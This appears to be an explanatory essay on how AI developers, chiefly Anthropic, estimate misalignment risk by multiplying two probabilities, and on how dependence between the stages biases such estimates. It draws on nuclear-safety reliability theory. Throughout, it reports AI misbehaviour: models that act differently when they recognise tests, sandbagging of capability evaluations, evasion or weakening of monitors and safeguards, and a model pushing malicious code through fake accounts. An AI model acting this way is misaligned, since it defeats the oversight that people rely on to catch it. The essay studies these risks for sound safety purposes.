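| Known | 100% | 0.05% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% | 50% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | 1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Total | | | | 0.23% |

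The pervasive row makes up most of the total even though its first factor is by far the smallest. With every other number unchanged, the total falls to 0.05% if "very unlikely" means one in a thousand and rises to 1.03% if it means one in twenty. Both are ordinary uses of the phrase, so two members of staff could sign the same assessment while their estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of about twenty.

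Words like "probably" also make it hard to see that a conclusion can be less likely than each of the steps it depends on. Anthropic argues in four steps that safeguards will probably prevent harm from most internal uses of its models. A model attempting harm would probably have to try several times, many of the attempts would probably happen where the company is monitoring, the company would probably notice at least one, and it would then probably stop the harm. If "probably" means 80% at each step, the chance that all four hold is only 41%. The chance of avoiding harm is at least that high, since an attempt can also fail by itself. For all four steps to hold with 80% probability, each needs about 95%, so "probably" has to mean something stronger in the steps than in the conclusion.

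A company can test the monitoring step. Anthropic's monitoring passes possible problems through a second stage that removes false alarms, and Mowshowitz points out that in two of the company's tests this stage also discarded most of the real problems. A measured detection rate like that could be used directly in the formula. Once the company replaces the rate with the word "likely", readers can't tell how much difference better monitoring would make.

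Anthropic has some reason to use words instead of numbers, because it has no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and a figure such as 0.23% would look far better founded than it is. For the separate risk from automated research, the company reports that its staff do not agree on a specific likelihood. But a range would convey that disagreement better than an undefined adjective does. Even a published definition of each term, such as 0.1% to 1% for "very unlikely", would let outsiders multiply the estimates and see which term matters most.

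### How the form developed

Anthropic first assessed the models it had deployed as of summer 2025, as practice for obligations it might later take on under its own safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe.

For the first stage of the estimate, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report makes four claims about Claude Opus 4.6. They concern what the company expected based on earlier models and training, what its alignment assessment found, whether the model could have undermined that assessment, and how well it can reason out of sight or carry out long tasks. The report explicitly leaves safeguards out of this stage, describes them afterwards, and then goes through the eight routes to harm one at a time. The April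 update kept much the same layout, and in August the company wrote the breakdown as a formula.

The February estimate covers sabotage that makes a global catastrophe considerably more likely, not the catastrophe itself. Anthropic gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. If the chance of a global catastrophe were otherwise 4%, a figure chosen for illustration, a 50% increase would raise it to 6%. If the 0.1% in the base example were the chance of such sabotage, it would add only 0.002 percentage points to the chance of a global catastrophe. Anthropic's rating is therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, which is the chance of a catastrophe rather than of sabotage that might lead to one.

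The February report also assesses both the risk that Anthropic's systems add to what other developers already impose and the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. A company can add little risk even when the industry as a whole is dangerous, so a rating of "low" needs to be labeled with the risk it refers to.

### What outside reviewers accept and dispute

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these assessments. For its review of the pilot, METR (2025) had access to the unredacted report and a draft of the company's internal review, received written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

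In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was over how well the alignment assessment could detect misalignment. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than elsewhere. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behavior that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

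This dispute is about the first stage. METR added that it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Uneventful use is weak evidence about a hidden disposition, so METR's agreement supports the overall rating more than it supports the company's view of P(M).

The review of the August misalignment section drew on less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. The review questions the report's methodology, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted a week later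 in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Reviewers with this kind of access can judge whether the ratings follow from the evidence the company describes, but they can't check that evidence, such as whether the monitoring works as well as the company believes, so their review can't settle whether "very unlikely" is right.

METR had far more access, including to extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, the point at which AI doing the research doubles the pace of AI progress.

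In both March and November, METR accepted the overall rating while disputing a claim that bears on it. The ratings may be sound, with some margin. Or "low" may cover such a wide range that a claim can weaken considerably without changing the rating. Even rough numbers would help distinguish these explanations. A reviewer who thought P(M) was three times too low could say so, and readers could see how that changed the total.

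### Starting from a limit

Anthropic starts with evidence about its models and ends with a rating. A developer can also start by deciding how much risk is acceptable, then work out what each factor would have to be. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* gives the example of RobotCorp, an invented company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use an AI coding agent to write their software. RobotCorp starts from its limit of 1 in 40,000 for harm from scheming.

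The verbal estimates in Anthropic's scheme are hard to check against such a limit. Suppose a company divided the 1 in 40,000 equally among the three kinds of misalignment, allowing 1 in 120,000 for each. If we assume again that unknown pervasive misalignment would lead to catastrophe without safeguards, and that safeguards prevent 60% of the harm, the probability that it exists would have to be below 1 in 48,000. Four arguments that each make it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" could hardly support so low a figure. RobotCorp's limit is meant for a robot maker, not for global catastrophes, but it would be odd to accept a higher probability of a much worse outcome.

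Setting a limit in advance also determines what happens if the argument fails, which a rating of "low" does not. The company has to improve the safeguards, restrict the agent or decide against using it. In the RobotCorp trial, working through the case changed the proposed system and the decision as well as the argument. However, people who know the limit can choose factors that multiply to just below it. When hardly any of the factors can be measured, people can easily do this without noticing, so the limit's reliability depends on how well reviewers question the inputs.

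### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the rest of the industry

RobotCorp's argument about scheming starts from a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. Google DeepMind argued that a model that does badly on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims. In two-stage terms, P(H given M) is then close to zero, so the argument needs no estimate of P(M).

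This kind of argument is simpler than Anthropic's and avoids the hard question of what a model's aims are, but it holds only while the model lacks the relevant capability. Once models pass the tests, a developer must again argue about aims and safeguards. One problem raised in the RobotCorp trial is that AI may become more capable while a company is still relying on the case, and flawed code may already be in products by the time anyone detects it. Another is that a company like RobotCorp would benefit from a safety case for the general-purpose model it is building on, but the leading developers don't currently make these available.

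Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' claims about loss of control, including OpenAI's, are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Anthropic's August report is easier to check than most such claims because it separates its factors and gives the argument for each. Its ratings are still hard to prove wrong. If outsiders found a new form of misalignment, Anthropic could move it from "unknown" to "known", rate the harm "low" and leave the total unchanged. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can form their own estimates.

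## When is it valid to multiply the two numbers?

By the chain rule, multiplying P(M) by P(H given M) is valid as long as the second number describes the futures that contain a misaligned model. Forecasters often have an average chance of misalignment and an average chance of catastrophe instead, each worked out separately. Multiplying those averages can look like the same calculation, such as 5% × 2%, but it is valid only if the two chances don't vary together.

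Forecasters use averages because nobody knows what state the world is in, such as whether alignment is easy or hard. For a given state, let p be the chance that a developer deploys a misaligned model, and let q be the chance of catastrophe if one does. Both may vary from state to state. It is natural to average p and q separately and multiply the averages, especially if one team studies the model and another studies the safeguards.

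### Easy and hard worlds

Suppose there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy and a 10% chance that it is hard, with these invented figures for each case:

| | Alignment is easy (90%) | Alignment is hard (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a misaligned deployment | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| q, chance of catastrophe if there is one | 0.5% | 50% | 5.45% |
| p × q, risk in that state | 0.005% | 25% | 2.5% |

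Multiplying the two averages gives 0.32%. The true risk is 2.5%, nearly eight times as high, even though all of the forecaster's starting figures were correct.

Counting futures accounts for the rest of the risk. Of 10,000 equally plausible futures, 9,000 are easy and contain 90 misaligned deployments and, on average, about half a catastrophe. The other 1,000 are hard and contain 500 misaligned deployments and 250 catastrophes. About 250 of the 590 misaligned deployments therefore end in catastrophe, so P(H given M) is 42%.

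The 5.45% is the answer to a different question: how dangerous would a misaligned deployment be in a world picked at random? But misaligned deployments are much more common in hard worlds, which contain 85% of them. The correct conditional therefore weights each state by how likely it is to produce a misaligned model:

P(H given M) = E[pq] / E[p]

Here E[ ] means the average over all states, weighted by their probabilities. The top line is the total risk, and the bottom line is the first-stage credence.

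A forecaster who estimates P(H given M) directly has to do this weighting by judgment. The deployment of a misaligned model would be evidence that alignment is hard, and the forecaster must take that into account before estimating the chance of catastrophe. A forecaster who assumes that a misaligned model has been deployed, but doesn't revise their view of how hard alignment is, will give an answer closer to 5% than to 42%.

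### The covariance term

Covariance measures how far two uncertain quantities rise and fall together. To calculate it, take each quantity's distance from its own average, multiply the two distances, and average the result over all the states:

Cov(p, q) = E[(p − E[p]) × (q − E[q])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Once averaged, three of them are E[p]E[q], two with a minus sign and one with a plus, so the right-hand side reduces to E[pq] − E[p]E[q]. Rearranging gives the true risk:

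E[pq] = E[p]E[q] + Cov(p, q)

In the example, multiplying the averages gives a risk of 0.32%. The covariance adds 2.18 percentage points, which is most of the true 2.5%.

The covariance is zero if either chance is the same in every state. A forecaster who is unsure about p but confident that q is 2% in every state can therefore multiply the averages without error. The covariance can also be negative. If developers put the tightest restrictions on the models they trust least, a misaligned deployment might be most likely in the states where it is least dangerous. Swapping the two values of q in the table makes the covariance negative. The product of the averages is then 2.7%, but the true risk is under 0.5%.

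Nuclear engineers have known for decades a special case of this identity, in which p and q are the same quantity and their covariance is its variance. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) work through a system with two valves in parallel, which fails only if neither valve opens. Engineers estimate the failure probability of both valves from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one, it is too low for the other. The average estimate is 0.0015. Squaring that gives a system failure probability of 2.3 in a million, but averaging the squares over the range of possible values gives 6 in a million, about 2.7 times as high.

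The valves in this example don't share a physical fault, so squaring the failure probability would be correct if the engineers knew it exactly. The dependence comes entirely from their uncertainty about that probability, and Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to model this dependence separately from faults that can disable several components at once.

They fix this by drawing one possible value of the failure probability, using it for both valves, calculating the system's risk, and repeating with many draws. The equivalent for AI is to multiply p and q within each possible state of the world, then average the products across states. The table built on Greenblatt's five plans has this form, since it pairs each level of effort with its own takeover risk before adding up the rows.

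Drouin and colleagues also warn against discarding combinations of failures early because their probability looks negligible, since the calculation may have left out the covariance. In the two-state example, a company that ignored any risk below 1% would dismiss the calculated risk of 0.32%, even though the actual risk is 2.5%.

Averaging over forecasters can cause the same error. Eleven of Carlsmith's reviewers gave enough figures to split their estimates after the premise about alignment difficulty. Their first-stage estimates average 28% and their second-stage estimates 39%, which multiply to 11%. Multiplying each reviewer's own two numbers and then averaging gives 16%. This is higher because reviewers who thought the first stage likely mostly thought the second likely too, with a few exceptions such as Wallace. For a reader who gives all eleven equal weight, 16% is the right figure. If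 a summary published only the two averages, a reader who multiplied them would get an estimate about a third too low.

### What the averages alone can tell us

If the 5% and 2% in the base example are separate averages, and nobody has said how p and q vary together, the true risk could be anything from 0 to 2%.

If p averages 5% and q averages 2%, the risk can be anywhere from zero to 2%. It can't be higher because p is never more than 100%, so p × q is never more than q. The risk is 2% if a misaligned deployment is certain and would certainly cause a catastrophe in 2% of states, while in another 3% the deployment is certain but harmless. The risk is zero if misaligned models are deployed only in states where they would do no harm. P(H given M) can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

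If we know only the separate probabilities of two events, a and b, the probability that both happen is at least a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of a and b. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) traces at least part of this result to George Boole in 1854. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can narrow the range without some information about how the events depend on each other.

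Knowing only the direction of the dependence still narrows the range. If a forecaster is sure that p and q don't tend to move in opposite directions, the simple product becomes the lower limit, and the range for the base example becomes 0.1% to 2%. Ferson and colleagues call the idea that analysts can ignore dependence one of the "pernicious myths" of their field, and they note that even analysts who know better sometimes ignore it because they lack data.

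Knowing how widely p and q vary lowers the upper limit on the combined probability. Littlewood and Povyakalo had heard safety assessors say that they multiply deliberately pessimistic values to make up for dependence they can't measure. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (2013) proves that adding one standard deviation to each average before multiplying is pessimistic enough. If the standard deviations in the base example were as large as the averages, the upper limit would be 10% × 4% = 0.4%. In the two-state example, the method gives 4.2%, above the true 2.5%. It only works if the standard deviations are realistic, though, and a forecaster who hasn't thought about hard worlds will make them too small.

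### A shutdown system with a "possibly perfect" channel

The most careful analysis of a product like P(M) × P(H given M) comes from nuclear safety. Littlewood and Rushby study systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state, in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). Their example was the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary channel ran about 100,000 lines of software, too much for anyone to claim that it had no faults. The secondary channel was hard-wired and far simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design had none.

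Littlewood and Rushby use a different kind of probability for each channel. For the complex channel, they use the probability f that it fails on a randomly selected demand, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. For the simple channel, they use the probability g that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. If the simple channel is perfect, it will never fail, however long it runs.

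They then show that the chance of the whole system failing on a demand is at most f × g. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. To be cautious, they assume that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. By the chain rule, this is g times the chance that the complex channel fails given that the simple one is imperfect. If the assessors already know f, learning that the simple channel is imperfect doesn't change the chance they assign to the complex channel failing on this demand, so the conditional chance is f.

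This last step doesn't work for two ordinary channels that each fail occasionally. Some demands are harder than others, so if one channel has failed, the demand was probably a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail too. Experiments with separately developed programs have repeatedly shown that engineers can't assume such programs fail independently. The chance that both fail is the product of their failure probabilities plus a covariance, the same identity as before with demands in place of states of the world. Possible perfection avoids the problem because whether a program has any flaws doesn't depend on which demand it receives, even though a hard demand may expose one.

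### How uncertainty brings the dependence back

All of this assumes that the assessors know f and g. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain the difference with two urns. The balls in the first urn are all the demands the system could face, and a ball is black if the complex channel would fail on it. The balls in the second are all the programs that the developers of the simple channel might have written, and a ball is black if the program isn't good enough. ("Good enough" in their version means quasi-perfect, or so reliable that it would probably never fail in the lifetime of every system that uses it.)

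Suppose somebody draws one ball from each urn. If we know what fraction of each urn is black, we learn nothing about the second ball from the first. But if we don't know the fractions, a black ball from the first urn suggests that the engineering problem is difficult, and so that the second urn may hold more black balls than we thought. The first draw changes our beliefs about what is in the second urn, but the draws don't influence each other.

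In Littlewood and Rushby's practical version of this, assessors who see the complex channel fail in testing may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so lose confidence in the simple channel too. The assessors' risk is E[fg], the average of the product over everything they think possible, and it exceeds E[f] × E[g] if their confidence in the two channels rises and falls together.

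In principle, assessors could write down a probability for every combination of f and g, but few people can do that reliably. Littlewood and Rushby propose a shortcut. The assessors set aside a probability C that some shared failure has defeated both channels, for instance because both rest on the same mistaken requirement. In that case they assume the worst, that the complex channel is certain to fail and the simple one is certain to be imperfect. If C covers all the dependence, they can multiply as usual in the remaining cases:

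risk ≤ C + (1 − C) × f* × g*

Here f* and g* are the average estimates of f and g, excluding cases where either is certain. When C is small, C + E[f] × E[g] is a simpler and slightly more cautious limit.

An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows the kind of failure that C has to cover. Two engines lost power because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The plane had two computers to move fuel between tanks, and the one rated healthier was in charge, but it could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device also monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system used its readings only if both computers had failed. The same error, counting a computer as healthy when it could not control the pumps, therefore disabled both the pumping and the backup warning. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

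For a well-made two-channel system, Littlewood and Rushby suggest a C of 1 in 100,000, an f* of 1 in 1,000 and a g* of 1 in 100. The product of f* and g* is 1 in 100,000, and adding C brings the total to 2 in 100,000. Reducing f* and g* to 1 in 10,000 each would cut the product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear assessors recommend against claiming a probability below 1 in 100,000 for shared faults, however good the evidence looks.

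### The base example with a shared failure

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that something has defeated both the company's efforts to align its model and its protection against a misaligned one. The 5% and 2% apply otherwise. The risk rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%:

1% + 99% × 5% × 2% ≈ 1.1%

The first-stage credence barely changes, from 5% to about 6%. Almost all the extra risk comes from the rise in P(H given M) from 2% to 18%, because the protection is now certain to fail in about a sixth of misaligned deployments. Better alignment or better safeguards of the usual kind would hardly help. For example, halving the 5% lowers the total only to 1.05%. Even a C of 0.1%, which many people would round to zero, doubles the original estimate.

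This method can also overstate the risk, since it treats every shared problem as a complete failure of both stages. In the two-state example, C would naturally be the whole 10% chance of a hard world. The limit is then just over 10%, four times the true risk, because the chances of misalignment and catastrophe in a hard world were only 50% each. A forecaster who can describe the hard world in that much detail should calculate the risk state by state. C is more useful when the forecaster suspects that a shared failure exists but can't describe it.

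Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid choosing C by asking assessors only how confident they are in each number separately. Littlewood and Rushby summarize the rule for combining the answers as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, someone who is 95% confident that p is below 5%, and 90% confident that q is below 2%, can be at least 85% confident that p × q is below 0.1%, because the chance that at least one of the two claims is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%.

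But this is a statement of confidence, not an estimate of the risk. The remaining 15% could include cases where catastrophe is certain. Another of Littlewood and Povyakalo's results allows for those cases, and it shows that the average risk could be as high as 5.3%, over fifty times the product. If the assessors can also rule out any value of p or q above 50%, the limit falls to about 1.5%. Ruling out the worst cases helps them much more than making the 5% or the 2% more precise.

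### How far the analogy goes

A model and its safeguards resemble the two channels at Sizewell B in some ways. A model is either misaligned or not, just as the simple channel is either imperfect or not, while safeguards, like the complex channel, work on some occasions and fail on others. A misaligned model leads to catastrophe only if the safeguards also fail. As at Sizewell B, we can make a cautious assumption, here that a misaligned model would attempt harm at every opportunity, which can only raise the estimate. Beliefs about the two parts are also dependent here, since a company that finds a flaw in its tests has reason to doubt both its view of the model and its view of the safeguards.

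The analogy fails at the step where Littlewood and Rushby replace a conditional chance with f. At Sizewell B, a flaw in the simple channel doesn't make the complex channel more likely to fail. But a misaligned model might act when the safeguards are likely to fail, or weaken them itself. Suppose the safeguards would fail to prevent a catastrophe 2% of the time if harmful actions were accidental, but 20% of the time if the model were trying to get past them. Multiplying a 5% chance of deploying a misaligned model by 2% gives 0.1%, but the correct figure is 5% × 20%, or 1%. The company could make this mistake even if it knew all these numbers exactly. To avoid it, the company has to use the chance that its safeguards fail against a misaligned model, as the chain rule requires. It can't get that number from a record of good performance with well-behaved models.

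The claim of possible perfection is also much harder to support for an AI model. For the simple channel, Littlewood and Rushby envisage a precise specification and, ideally, a machine-checked proof that the channel meets it. With such evidence, they consider a g* between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that this engineering tradition requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which people consider infeasible for AI. A first-stage credence of 5% may still be reasonable, but it rests mostly on observations of the model's behavior.

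The analogy fits better with the roles reversed. Littlewood and Rushby also analyze aircraft systems in which a complex channel does all the work and a simple, formally verified monitor raises an alarm if that channel becomes unsafe. A developer could treat its model as the complex channel and a simple safeguard, such as a fixed block on certain actions, as the monitor that might be perfect. This would work only for harms that someone can define precisely in advance, and even then, as with the A340, the definition may be wrong.

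Random testing can support an f as low as about 1 in 10,000, but only if each kind of demand comes up in the tests exactly as often as in real use and the testers can always tell a success from a failure. A misaligned model's attempts, however, need not resemble a random sample of ordinary use. Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone insufficient even for conventional systems that need very high confidence.

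Anyone who measures how often safeguards fail per attempt has to convert the result to cover the whole period of use before multiplying. Littlewood and Rushby's limit applies to a single demand, whereas the 2% in the base example covers several years of use. Zhao and colleagues expect a reactor protection system to face about 100 demands in 50 years. If a misaligned model made 100 separate attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87%, and the overall risk would be 4.3% instead of 0.1%. No matter how many attempts the model makes, the overall risk from misalignment can't exceed P(M), which is 5% here. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues point out that a program's chance of running without failure, however long it runs, is at least the chance that it is perfect.

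Nobody has a well-founded value of C for AI. The 1 in 100,000 used for reactors assumes that the two channels share almost nothing except their most basic safety requirements. An AI company usually trains the model, designs the tests and builds the safeguards itself, so more shared factors could affect both stages. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this could matter for AI safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together. After comparing seven techniques with seven general ways of failing, they tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses.

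Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical and covers techniques for training and designing models, which belong to the first stage. They deliberately leave out monitoring and similar controls, but consider them promising additions because these controls work so differently from the techniques they compare. This difference is a reason to expect less overlap between the two stages than among alignment techniques, but it doesn't make C negligible. With a C of 1%, even ten otherwise independent techniques would leave a risk of 1%.

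## Where does dependence between the two stages hide?

The two stages depend on each other whenever something affects both the chance that developers deploy a misaligned model and the chance of catastrophe if they do. These factors are easy to miss because each looks like an ordinary part of one estimate. For example, a forecaster may remember that a careless company is more likely to train a misaligned model but forget that the same company probably has weaker safeguards.

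A shared factor distorts the result only while people are unsure of it, because a known factor can't create a covariance. For example, if everyone knows how capable a model is, both estimates can assume that level of capability.

| Shared factor | P(M) | P(H given M) | Ignoring it makes the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | Unclear | Higher | Probably too low |
| A careless or hurried developer | Higher | Higher | Too low |
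| Wider deployment | Higher, if misalignment can spread during use | Higher | Too low |
| A false assumption behind both estimates | Higher | Higher | Too low |
| A pass in a safety test | Lower | Often higher | Too low |
| A developer that expects misalignment and prepares for it | Higher | Lower | Too high |
| Misalignment that shows itself early | Higher | Lower | Too high |

### Capability

More capable models can do more damage and are harder to contain, so capability raises P(H given M). Redwood Research points out that AIs are getting better at finding exploits, which makes it more plausible that they could get past ordinary security measures.

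The effect on P(M) is less clear. Anthropic tested its models for biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing. This had generally become less common as the models became more capable, but Claude Mythos 5 did unusually badly. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models".

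Mowshowitz expects tipping points. A model that understands the consequences of getting caught has reason to hold back until an attempt is likely to work, which may be long after it first becomes able to try. Attempts and successes would then start at about the same time. A forecaster who had watched weaker models attempt nothing would underestimate both stages. In its list of limitations, Anthropic includes the similar possibility that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

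Capability matters most as a shared factor in long-range forecasts such as Carlsmith's, because nobody knows what AI will be able to do decades from now. When a model already exists, its developer has measured most of what it can do, and the main uncertainty is about abilities the model might be hiding.

### Competence and haste

A careless developer is more likely both to train a misaligned model and to leave gaps in its safeguards. Suppose two companies each release one model. The careful company has a 2% chance of deploying a misaligned model and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe if it does. For the careless company, the chances are 8% and 3.5%. The averages are 5% and 2%, as in the base example, and multiplying them gives a risk of 0.1% per model. The actual average risk is 0.145%, because four-fifths of the misaligned deployments come from the careless company.

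Anthropic's August report disclosed errors in both training and safeguards. Mowshowitz lists a production run that trained directly on misaligned behavior. The company also put a good deal of grading pressure on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to write what graders like. Some unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons were off for eleven months, across 133 million contractor chats. That failure concerns misuse, but the company could make the same mistake with other safeguards.

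These errors don't show that Anthropic is more careless than its competitors, which may have disclosed less. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad, and he credits the company for reporting them.

Haste also links the two stages. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's review of a new model before internal use is much shorter than its main review and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. METR thinks AI may already have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, the company has less time both to examine each model and to prepare for one that turns out badly.

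### The scale of deployment

Wider use gives a misaligned model more chances to do harm and brings out flaws that tests missed. If a flaw appears in one conversation in a million, testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it, but 100 million conversations with users would produce it about 100 times.

Scale doesn't change whether a newly trained model is misaligned, but it can raise P(M) if misalignment spreads during use, a danger Redwood Research warns about. Redwood also says that company risk reports, apart from Anthropic's report on Mythos, have not explicitly discussed such spread. Most companies' reports therefore leave this factor out of both stages.

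A model can be deployed extensively even when its release is limited. In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to only certain customers but used it heavily inside the company for coding, data generation and other work. Several of the eight routes to harm that the company identifies, such as poisoning the training data of future models, involve this kind of internal use.

### What passing a test does to both numbers

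A safety test lowers P(M), the chance that a misaligned model is deployed, since misaligned models are more likely to fail it. But the misaligned models that pass are disproportionately the ones that are good at passing tests, and those may also be the most dangerous.

We can show this in the base example by splitting its 5% into two types of misaligned model. A clumsy model misbehaves often and openly. The credence in this type is 4%, and the chance of catastrophe if the company deploys one is 0.5%. A patient model behaves well until it has a good chance of succeeding. The credence in this type is 1%, and the chance of catastrophe if the company deploys one is 8%. The average chance of catastrophe across the two types, weighted by credence, is still 2%.

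Now suppose the company's tests catch 90% of clumsy models and 10% of patient ones, while aligned models always pass. The table covers 100,000 equally plausible futures and counts catastrophes only in futures with a misaligned model.

| Type of model | Futures | Catastrophes without testing | Futures in which the model passes | Catastrophes after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 4,000 | 20 | 400 | 2 |
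| Patient | 1,000 | 80 | 900 | 72 |
| Aligned | 95,000 | 0 | 95,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100 | 96,300 | 74 |

After a pass, P(M) is 1,300 out of 96,300, or about 1.35%. But P(H given M) rises from 2% to about 5.7%, because most of the remaining misaligned models are patient. The risk is 74 out of 96,300, or 0.077%, which is 23% lower than before the test. If the company's staff updated P(M) but left P(H given M) at 2%, they would get a risk of 0.027% and believe testing had cut it by 73%.

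That 73% would be right if the tests caught both types equally often. The tests catch 74% of misaligned models overall, but almost all of the ones they catch are clumsy. Raising the detection rate for clumsy models from 90% to 99% would lower the risk after a pass only from 0.077% to 0.075%, while raising the rate for patient models from 10% to 20% would lower it to 0.069%.

So far, the company has not released the models that fail. In practice it may retrain them until they pass. Suppose retraining turns one in ten of the 3,600 clumsy models that failed into a patient model that passes, and fixes the rest. The company then has 1,260 patient models and 400 clumsy ones in use, and the risk is 0.103%, slightly higher than if it had never tested any models.

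An experiment that Mowshowitz describes gives some reason to worry about this. Anthropic took an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and trained it to seek reward on its tasks, even by cheating. On one set of tasks, the trained model cheated much less often when the instructions described the tasks as a test for cheating, and it often wrote in its reasoning that the test called for this behavior. Before the extra training, the same description made little difference. Anthropic set out to create a reward-seeker, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

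A misaligned model can pass safety tests without acting strategically. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes conditional misalignment, in which a model passes standard safety evaluations but misbehaves in contexts that the evaluators don't know to test. Dependence between the two stages requires only that such a model passes more often than other misaligned models and does more harm afterwards.

Nobody knows how often assessments detect misaligned models. Anthropic argued in April that its assessment would probably have detected Mythos Preview if the model had been coherently misaligned, meaning that it consistently pursued bad goals. A post from Redwood Research examining that argument argues that current assessments aren't critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. On that view, an unreliable assessment would matter little today but much more once models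 are stronger.

There is already a dispute over whether better test results mean safer models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models were aware of being tested.

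If training has improved the models, P(M) has fallen. If the models have become better at recognizing tests, some clumsy models may have become patient ones. Suppose half of the clumsy models did, leaving 2% of all models clumsy and 3% patient. The share of models that fail the test would drop from 3.7% to 2.1%, which looks like progress, but the risk after a pass would almost triple, to 0.22%. This is the pessimistic reading, since a model can recognize a test without having bad aims to hide.

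### One assumption under both stages

In its August report, Anthropic begins its case by claiming that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit the harm they do.

In the first stage, this claim makes it reassuring that Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and not found it. In the second, the claim supports the company's confidence that it would catch and stop a model that tried to do harm. Anthropic states that if the claim is false, many of its other claims fail too, and Mowshowitz agrees.

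Suppose staff are 90% confident in a claim that both estimates depend on. If the claim is true, the chance of deploying a misaligned model is 3%, and the chance of catastrophe if one is deployed is 1%. If it is false, the chances are 23% and 11%. These invented figures average 5% and 2%, but the overall risk is 0.28%, nearly three times the 0.1% that comes from multiplying the averages. About nine-tenths of that risk comes from the 10% chance that the claim is false. One reviewer could check the 5% and another the 2%, and both could find their number reasonable without noticing that the two numbers are low only if the same claim is true.

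Earlier reports had a similar structure. In April, Anthropic's case included the judgment that Mythos Preview wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. METR noted in March that the report on Claude Opus 4.6 made four general claims that counted against sabotage by any of the eight routes. If one of those claims is false, several of the eight risk estimates could be too low, so they aren't eight separate reasons for confidence.

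In Anthropic's tests, models did poorly at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions, which is evidence that their covert capabilities are weak. But a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize these tests and do badly on purpose, so the evidence is weakest in the case that matters. Mowshowitz raises this problem, though he finds some reassurance in tools that examine a model's internal workings. He thinks covert capabilities are probably weak for now but will get stronger. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

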